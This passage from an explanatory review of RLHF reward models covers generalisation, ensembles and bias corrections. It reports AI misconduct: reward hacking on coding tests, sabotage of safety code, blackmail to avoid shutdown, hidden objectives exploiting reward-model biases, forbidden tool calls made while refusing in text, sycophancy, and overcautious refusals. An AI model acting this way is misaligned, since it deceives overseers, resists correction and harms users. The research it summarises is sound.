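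Comparing answers to different prompts is a more direct test of whether RLHF imposes one style everywhere. The Llama models' answers were slightly more alike after RLHF, which Kirk and colleagues took as the first rigorous evidence of this effect. In the OPT models, the difference, averaged over three measures, shrank from 0.18 with 125 million parameters to 0.05 with 1.3 billion and zero with 6.7 billion. The evidence for a general loss of variety across prompts is therefore much weaker than the evidence for a loss among answers to the same prompt. These measures would also not detect a small habit, since occasionally mentioning a goblin barely changes the overall variety of the text.

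When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty from 0.01 to 1, answers to the same prompt became less varied and generally worse. In the exact solution to the training objective, a stronger penalty would instead restore the lost variety.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* distinguishes variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its finished answers, and finds that supervised and reward-based training affect them differently. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a generalisation bound proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training examples, so four times as much data halves it. They assume that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the data cover those features well enough. A goblin-like side effect can arise when training covers the persona but gives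 little information about ordinary prompts.

### Biases that a model had only read about

The shared features need not be visible in the prompts. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model on synthetic documents that described 52 invented biases of reward models. These included preferences for recipes that contain chocolate and for a particular way of writing variable names in Python. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases, leaving out the other five.

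The model also exploited the five held-out biases. Training on variable names should not by itself teach a model to add chocolate to a recipe, since the two behaviours have almost nothing in common on the surface. The link between them was the documents' claim that reward models score both highly. The result suggests that training generalised to something like "do whatever reward models score highly", with the model relying on the documents to determine what that was.

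The set-up was highly artificial. The researchers invented the biases, supplied the documents and rewarded dozens of exploits to create a model with a hidden objective, which teams of auditors then tried to discover. The experiment shows that such generalisation is possible, but not that ordinary RLHF produces it. Some of the same conditions exist outside the laboratory, because pretraining text includes research papers on real biases of reward models, such as those towards length and agreement. The researchers didn't test whether a model that reads about those biases and is rewarded for exploiting a few of them would exploit the rest.

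### Good behaviour in chat that does not reach agentic tasks

Trained habits can also spread less than developers want. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a pretrained model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew allowed such cheating. The model learned to cheat and began to misbehave in unrelated tests. In one, it tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time.

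The researchers then tried to repair the model with RLHF on ordinary chat prompts. This worked mainly on prompts like those it covered. The model behaved well in tests that resembled chat, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model acts through tools instead of only replying. The original fault lay in coding tests that gave full marks for cheating, not in a preference reward.

Anthropic found a similar but unintended gap in its released models. In experimental scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers whether faulty rewards had encouraged this or whether post-training had failed to discourage behaviour from the pretrained model. The company now favours the second explanation, because when it trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its alignment data was standard chat-based RLHF data with no agentic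 tool use. This is the developer's own diagnosis, but it matches the experiment. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that frontier models acting as agents still fail in other ways, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

A more direct comparison gives models the same request with and without tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) did this with five open models and 384 sets of matched harmful requests. It used fixed rules to flag unsafe tool calls, such as calls requesting protected patient data.

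| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all harmful requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |

The last column would be zero if refusal carried over perfectly. It is not far below the column before it, so a refusal in chat gives little information about what these models do with tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every call was unsafe, so its low figure doesn't indicate safer judgement. The versions with tools also named specific tools, so a change of wording may explain some of the difference.

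A model can even attempt an action and refuse it in the same exchange. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It recorded 219 cases in which a model attempted a forbidden tool call but declined the request in its final message, under a system prompt that told the models to check whether each action was authorised. The study scored the calls with an enforcement library that Cartagena develops. Both studies show a gap between what models say and what they do, but neither trained a model, so they don't establish how much of the gap comes from preference training.

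### When good behaviour transfers as well

In the simplified model, good and bad habits spread by the same formula. A refusal learned in chat should carry over to agentic tasks if the model uses much the same features to decide whether to reply and whether to call a tool. There is some evidence that this varies between models. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained models on refusals in plain text, with no tool calls in the data. The training reduced harmful tool use by about 62 percentage points in Mistral Nemo 12B, 55 in Hermes 3 and 20 in Llama 3.1 8B, and all three models still made roughly 95% or more of the harmless calls. The same method did not work reliably in other models, and each result came from a single run.

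Broader training prompts can help even when they don't resemble the final test. Anthropic, in a passage quoted on ice-ice-bear's personal blog (2026), describes adding tool definitions and system prompts to chat environments that required no agentic action. Mixing these with simple chat environments produced a small but significant increase in how fast the model improved on tests designed to tempt it into misbehaving. MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that more varied RLHF prompts prevented the gap left by chat prompts alone.

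The effects of training directly on agentic tasks may last longer than developers would expect. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) started with four models that had already received safety training but scored poorly on 144 tasks with simulated tools. Further safety training greatly improved their scores, and 84% of the gain remained after later helpfulness training.

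Sometimes a model also needs a suitable way to decline. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and GPT-5 agents never refused harmful tasks in a basic set-up, but refused over 90% of them once the system made refusal an explicit action and had the model reason about safety first. The weights were the same in both cases, so at least part of the failure to refuse came from the basic set-up.

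The text around a reward can change what a model learns from it. The documents in Marks and colleagues' experiment helped a fault to spread, but developers can also use documents to spread good behaviour. Anthropic reports that model spec midtraining, which teaches a model the content of the document setting out how it should behave, improves how the model generalises from later alignment training. MacDiarmid and colleagues changed only the instructions for the flawed coding tasks, telling the model that cheating was acceptable there. The model still cheated on more than 99% of the tasks, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

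## Penalising uncertain rewards and removing known biases

Developers can limit the damage from a faulty reward model without collecting new comparisons. They can lower the reward wherever the reward model's score seems uncertain. They don't need to know what is wrong with the model to do this, but they do need a way to measure the uncertainty. They can also identify a specific bias, such as a preference for long answers, and remove it from the score, though optimisation may then exploit a different bias.

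### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can estimate how uncertain a reward model's scores are by training an ensemble, a group of reward models that learn from the same comparisons but start from different random weights or see the data in a different order. The models usually give similar scores to answers like those in the preference data, because they have all fitted the same evidence. Their scores tend to differ on unusual answers, where random differences in training have more influence.

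Developers then combine the members' scores $r_1, \dots, r_m$ into one cautious reward. They can take the lowest score, or take the average and subtract a multiple of the standard deviation:

$$r_{\text{low}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad r_{\text{pen}} = \bar r - k\,s$$

Here $\bar r$ is the members' average score, $s$ is the standard deviation of their scores, and $k$ sets how cautious the rule is. Suppose three reward models score three answers to the question about the South African president.

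| Answer | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average | Lowest | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
| Page-long table of presidents | 4.0 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 1.3 | −0.6 | −0.66 |
| Wrong name, stated confidently | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.92 |

Training on model A alone would favour the table of presidents. The average of the three models still ranks the table above the correct name, but both cautious rules rank the table last. The rule that subtracts standard deviations does so for any $k$ above 0.17. The wrong name ranks first under every rule except model A's score alone, because all three models score it too high by about the same amount.

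Unlike a KL penalty, which discourages every move away from the reference policy, these rules discourage only moves towards answers on which the members disagree. However, they also lower the reward for good but unusual answers. They also need scores with a common zero point, which comparisons do not provide. A member whose scores were all 5 points lower would always supply the lowest score and in effect determine the reward alone. Subtracting each member's average score for the reference policy's answers to that prompt fixes this.

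### What ensembles gained

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both kinds of rule in an experiment modelled on Gao and colleagues', with a large reward model in place of human raters. Their version of the second rule subtracted a multiple of the variance. Under best-of-n sampling, the cautious rules almost eliminated overoptimisation and improved performance by up to 70%. Under PPO, the rules always reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without lowering performance. These results held with and without random noise in a quarter of the labels.

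That experiment suited ensembles well. The large model's choices defined the true reward, so the labels could contain random errors but not the systematic ones that human raters make.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on familiar data could give very different rewards once optimisation had changed the answers. Ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation, and they worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they shared one pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning. But even these ensembles did not eliminate overoptimisation, because policies could still exploit errors that all the members made.

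A simple breakdown of the error shows why. Write member $i$'s score as

$$r_i(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(x,y) + u_i(x,y)$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $b$ an error that all members share and $u_i$ an error of member $i$ alone. If the individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1, averaging five members reduces their combined effect to 0.45. The shared error $b$ stays the same however many members there are. It also adds nothing to the differences between members, so a penalty on disagreement ignores it. If raters tend to favour agreement with the user, every member trained on their choices will learn to favour it too.

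Separate pretraining would also matter in the earlier toy example, where the better answer was always the longer one, so the initial weights determined how much the reward model valued each feature. Ensemble members with different initial weights would disagree about a good short answer, which would show that the comparisons had not determined its reward. If they had the same initial weights, they would agree perfectly despite having no evidence about that answer.

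### Estimating uncertainty in a single reward model

A Bayesian estimate asks how much the weights could vary and still fit the comparisons. Liu and colleagues describe a reward model as a network that turns a prompt and answer into a list of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, followed by a layer that computes a weighted sum of them. If developers treat the list as fixed, fitting the last layer is a logistic regression on the differences between paired answers. A standard approximation then gives the variance of a predicted score difference:

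$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta r) \approx d^\top\Big(\Lambda + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, d_i d_i^\top\Big)^{-1} d$$

Here $d$ is the difference between the two new answers' lists, $d_i$ is the difference in the $i$th recorded comparison, $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the rater's choice, and $\Lambda$ is a matrix that expresses how tightly the weights were constrained before any data were used.

In the toy example, suppose each weight has a standard deviation of 1 before training. After 1,000 comparisons in which the better answer was one unit longer, the predicted score difference for another such pair has a standard deviation of about 0.10. For a pair in which the better answer is one unit shorter, it is still 1.41, the same as before training. The estimated uncertainty therefore stays high for pairs that the comparisons don't settle, which an ensemble with identical initial weights would miss.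 But it doesn't reveal the length bias if raters really prefer longer answers, because the data then support that bias.

This calculation is practical because it covers only the last layer. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama, the list has 4,096 entries, so the matrix has about 17 million entries. The calculation leaves out uncertainty about the billions of weights that produce the list.

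Recent work goes beyond subtracting a margin of error. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge When Your Reward Model Is Uncertain* (2025) estimates a reward model's uncertainty about each pair of answers and sends the uncertain pairs to a slower, more expensive language model that reasons before it judges. This did significantly better on reward model benchmarks than sending random pairs at the same cost, and it also improved RLHF. The judge provides new evidence about unusual answers instead of only discouraging them, though it has biases of its own. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the lowest-score rule by preparing the policy for the worst case among a whole set of possible reward functions, not just the few that developers trained.

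Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model and the distributional reward models can also give cautious scores, but neither estimates the reward model's uncertainty.

### Length bias

Unlike using an ensemble, removing a bias directly can work even if every reward model shares the bias. Researchers have tried to remove length bias more often than any other. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF raised the learned reward largely by making answers longer, and that a reward based purely on length reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning.

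The preference for length in the data is modest. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work by Findeis and colleagues in which a language model following a rule that favoured length matched 57.1% of raters' choices in Chatbot Arena and 57.7% in PRISM. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 57.1% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of 0.29. If a reference policy gives short and long answers equally often, training with that difference raises the share of long answers to 64% with β = 0.5 and to 95% with β = 0.1.

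Length carries some information about quality, so part of the preference for longer answers is justified. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that policies also produced longer answers when trained on written criteria instead of a reward model learned from preferences. Over 90% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded an answer for including something, and longer answers tended to meet more of these criteria.

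### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a trained reward model without retraining it. They first collect pairs of inputs that differ in one trait, such as the same answer with and without "I'm not entirely sure". They run both sets through the reward model and record the activations in its last layer, the list of numbers from which it computes the score. The average for the inputs with the trait minus the average for the inputs without it, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. They then subtract the part of every new activation $h$ that lies along this direction:

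$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

With α = 1, the correction removes that part entirely. To remove several biases, the researchers first make the directions perpendicular to one another.

If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, $r = \eta \cdot h$, the correction changes it to

$$r' = r - \alpha\,(\eta \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

Suppose $\eta \cdot p$ is 0.3, and $p \cdot h$ is 4 for a wordy answer and 1 for a concise one. The direction $p$ then adds 1.2 points to the wordy answer's score and 0.3 to the concise one's, so removing it takes away 0.9 points of the wordy answer's advantage. But if correct answers also tend to lie further along $p$ than incorrect ones, removing it also reduces their advantage over incorrect answers.

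To test for length bias, the researchers used school mathematics problems, because a solution can be made longer and stay just as correct. They compared an incorrect solution (about 184 words on average) with a correct one (about 171) and a padded correct one (about 477). An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often with or without padding. An older reward model from OpenAssistant chose the correct solution much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, had the opposite fault and sometimes preferred a shorter incorrect solution to a padded correct one. The correction significantly narrowed the gap between padded and unpadded results in both cases.

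The method also worked on answers unlike the mathematics solutions used to find the direction. On RewardBench 2, the older model's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. For one of the newer models, it rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31, as one would expect if that model had been penalising length too much.

The correction reduced the bias against hedges in all five reward models. Each model still preferred direct answers on questions where it had picked the right answer, and preferred hedged ones where it had not. The models also favoured certain positions in a list of options, with differences of 2 to 28 percentage points. The correction significantly reduced this variation in three of the five.

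The table shows how the strength of the correction affects the rank correlation between preferring a high-confidence label and picking out the correct answer. This correlation should be high.

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| Ai2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

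Full removal more than doubled the correlation in the Qwen-based model but more than halved it in the two Llama-based models. In those models, the direction apparently carried useful information about correctness as well as bias. Because a setting that helps one reward model can harm another, developers need labelled answers to choose α.

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% without correction and 69.3% with all three biases removed. Fein and colleagues conclude that the correction does not significantly reduce accuracy, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 percentage points, about the gap between the first and fifth reward models on the benchmark's leaderboard.

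### Biases that a single direction does not capture

The same method did not work on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues selected questions that each reward model could answer correctly, then added a suggested answer from the user. The five reward models agreed with the suggestion 24% to 63% of the time when it was wrong, and 60% to nearly 100% of the time when it was right.

Removing a direction for agreement could reduce agreement with wrong suggestions only by also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. A reward model should score agreement highly when the user is right, so the correction has to separate agreement from correctness. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty on agreement that avoids this problem only where developers can identify false beliefs.

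The researchers also found that reward models were sensitive to the writing styles of particular language models. For 4,800 answers, they measured how much more probable each answer was under one language model than under a group of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value across ten language models, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value with some of them. A policy could therefore raise its reward by imitating a favoured model's style. Fein and colleagues consider this bias, like sycophancy, too complex for a linear correction, because style is mixed up with content and may affect the score differently from prompt to prompt.

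### A bias that disappears only on average

A correction can remove the correlation between reward and length across a whole dataset but still leave one among answers to the same question, where it affects the policy. Suppose essay answers average 500 words and score 5, while factual answers average 100 words and score 1. Length has no effect on the score within either type, but across all the answers each extra word seems to add 0.01 points. If developers subtract 0.01 points per word, a 600-word essay scores 1 point less than an equally good 500-word essay. The overall correlation is gone, but the shorter of two equally good answers to the same question now scores higher.

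*Reward Bias Substitution* found something similar in real reward models. It compared removing a direction, as Fein and colleagues do, with an existing method that fits a curve relating reward to length across all prompts and subtracts it from the score. For each of 512 general requests from AlpacaEval and 807 mathematics problems from GSM8K, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers, and each of five reward models chose the best one. The table gives the absolute values of the length correlations.

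| Average over five reward models | No correction | Curve subtracted | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length correlation within a prompt, AlpacaEval | 0.103 | 0.116 | 0.035 |
| Length correlation within a prompt, GSM8K | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.007 |
| Accuracy of chosen answers, GSM8K | 62.1% | 61.2% | 62.8% |

Subtracting the curve cut the correlation across all AlpacaEval prompts from 0.316 to 0.037, but increased it among answers to the same prompt, which are the only answers best-of-n compares. With one reward model, the accuracy of the chosen mathematics answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

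Removing a direction did better than the curve method. On AlpacaEval, the answers chosen after removal had length-adjusted win rates of 51.5% to 54.4% against the uncorrected choices for four of the five reward models. For the fifth, the win rate was 46.2%, even though the length correlation had fallen. The comparison between the methods isn't independent, because the two papers share three authors. It also used the curve method at a fixed strength instead of tuning it for each reward model.

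### A length penalty that changed more than length

In the paper's main experiment, the researchers trained a policy with a penalty on length and looked for changes in other behaviour. They used GRPO on a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters, and a Skywork reward model that had led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The policy received

$$r' = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

With λ = 8, the penalty was 8 points for every extra 100 tokens. The policy was trained for 600 steps at each of three values of λ, with four random seeds for each value. It was then tested on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, which it had to answer in its own words while stating the probability that its answer was correct.

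| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

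The penalty shortened answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But on TriviaQA, the policy with the strongest penalty (λ = 8) was wrong more often, stated higher confidence, and was worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. All three changes were statistically significant. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy barely changed when the policy was trained without the penalty, so the penalty caused the changes, not the rest of the training.

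*Reward Bias Substitution* proposes that penalising length can replace a bias towards length with one towards confidence. The penalty discourages hedges because they take up space. Reward models already tend to score confident answers higher, so the policy can recover some of the lost reward by sounding surer.

Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without the penalty and by 0.43 with the strongest one. The gap grew because accuracy fell by 0.15 and confidence rose by 0.04. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the penalty harmed factual answers than that the policy had learned to earn its reward through confidence. The researchers suggest a more direct test but did not run it. It would check whether, among answers of equal length, the reward model's scores for the trained policy depended more on confidence. They also didn't measure how often the policy declined to answer,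 although they think an increase is unlikely to explain the results.

The penalty did not clearly affect sycophancy. When users challenged correct answers, the policy changed them to incorrect ones 58% of the time without the penalty, 65% with λ = 4 and 60% with λ = 8. Sycophancy can still be related to answer length. Eight models gave 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. A preference for short answers could therefore favour endorsement in some settings.

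The training experiment used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. TriviaQA accuracy also varied across the four runs with the strongest penalty, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.52. Training capped answers at 256 tokens, so the results may not carry over to longer answers.

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, provides some supporting evidence from other models. It applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was overly cautious refusal. The study gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

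### Why a fixed set of answers cannot settle the question

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a benchmark of existing answers, checking that scores no longer depend on length and that accuracy hasn't dropped. The benchmark doesn't contain the answers a policy will give after training on the corrected reward, so a correction that passes the test may still fail on those answers.

The covariance rule shows what the benchmark misses. Suppose a reward model adds up an answer's length ℓ, confidence and quality, and only quality belongs in the true reward. The correction removes length from the sum. If the three features have a normal distribution across the reference policy's answers, the approximation for weak optimisation becomes exact. Removing length from the reward then changes the average of any feature $g$ in the trained policy's answers by

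$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g,\ell)}{\beta}$$

The table applies this to four reference policies, with β = 1 and each feature measured in units of its standard deviation.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in true reward | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but more confident |
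| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful move to another bias |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model and the same correction, so a benchmark that scores a fixed set of answers gives identical results for each. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that this holds for anything calculated from a fixed set of answers, even if the benchmark includes each answer's true reward. Adding questions about confidence or sycophancy would not make the results differ, because each row's outcome depends on how features occur together in the reference policy's answers.

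The proof shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. It also counts any change in an unwanted feature, even a decrease, as a move to another bias. In the paper's version, the second unwanted feature becomes less common, but the proof also works if it becomes more common.

One exception is a test set of the reference policy's own answers. Developers who know β can reweight these answers to forecast what the trained policy would do, though such forecasts can miss rare answers.

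Many benchmarks also ignore the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the ranking of answers stays the same, and so does accuracy. But for a policy trained with a KL penalty, halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty's coefficient, β. Removing a bias usually changes the spread of the scores, so a change in the policy's behaviour can seem to come from removing the bias when it comes only from weaker or stronger optimisation.

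Benchmark accuracy still partly predicts how well a reward model works in use. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which the RewardBench accuracy of ten reward models had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well they worked under best-of-n, and 0.61 under PPO, but models with similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality.

### Testing the policy after the correction

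Developers can find out which of the four results they have by optimising the same reference policy against the reward model before and after the correction, using either best-of-n or a short training run. They then compare the two resulting policies' answers on true reward and on other features that the correction might have affected. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that these measurements are enough to separate the four results. The proof is short because the results are defined by the same measurements.

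Developers cannot observe the true reward, so they need correct answers or a judge that does not share the reward model's biases. The results can also depend on the reference policy, and the paper recommends testing at least two, from different model families. It suggests tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

If the true reward falls, trying the correction at lower strengths can help identify the cause. If a lower strength improves the true reward, the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, the correction has probably removed something that raters had good reason to value.

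The researchers surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out that it had replaced one bias with another. Five had lowered the true reward in at least one setting, two of them in the researchers' own best-of-64 tests. Twelve had improved the trained policy by their developers' measure, but without the necessary checks on other features. For the remaining 13, nobody had measured the true reward after optimisation.

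A test of the trained policy can detect only changes in the features that developers choose to measure. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) examined the same Skywork reward model that the length experiment used. It found ten traits that the reward model scored higher but a leading language model rated worse, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A test that measured only length, confidence and sycophancy would miss these three traits.
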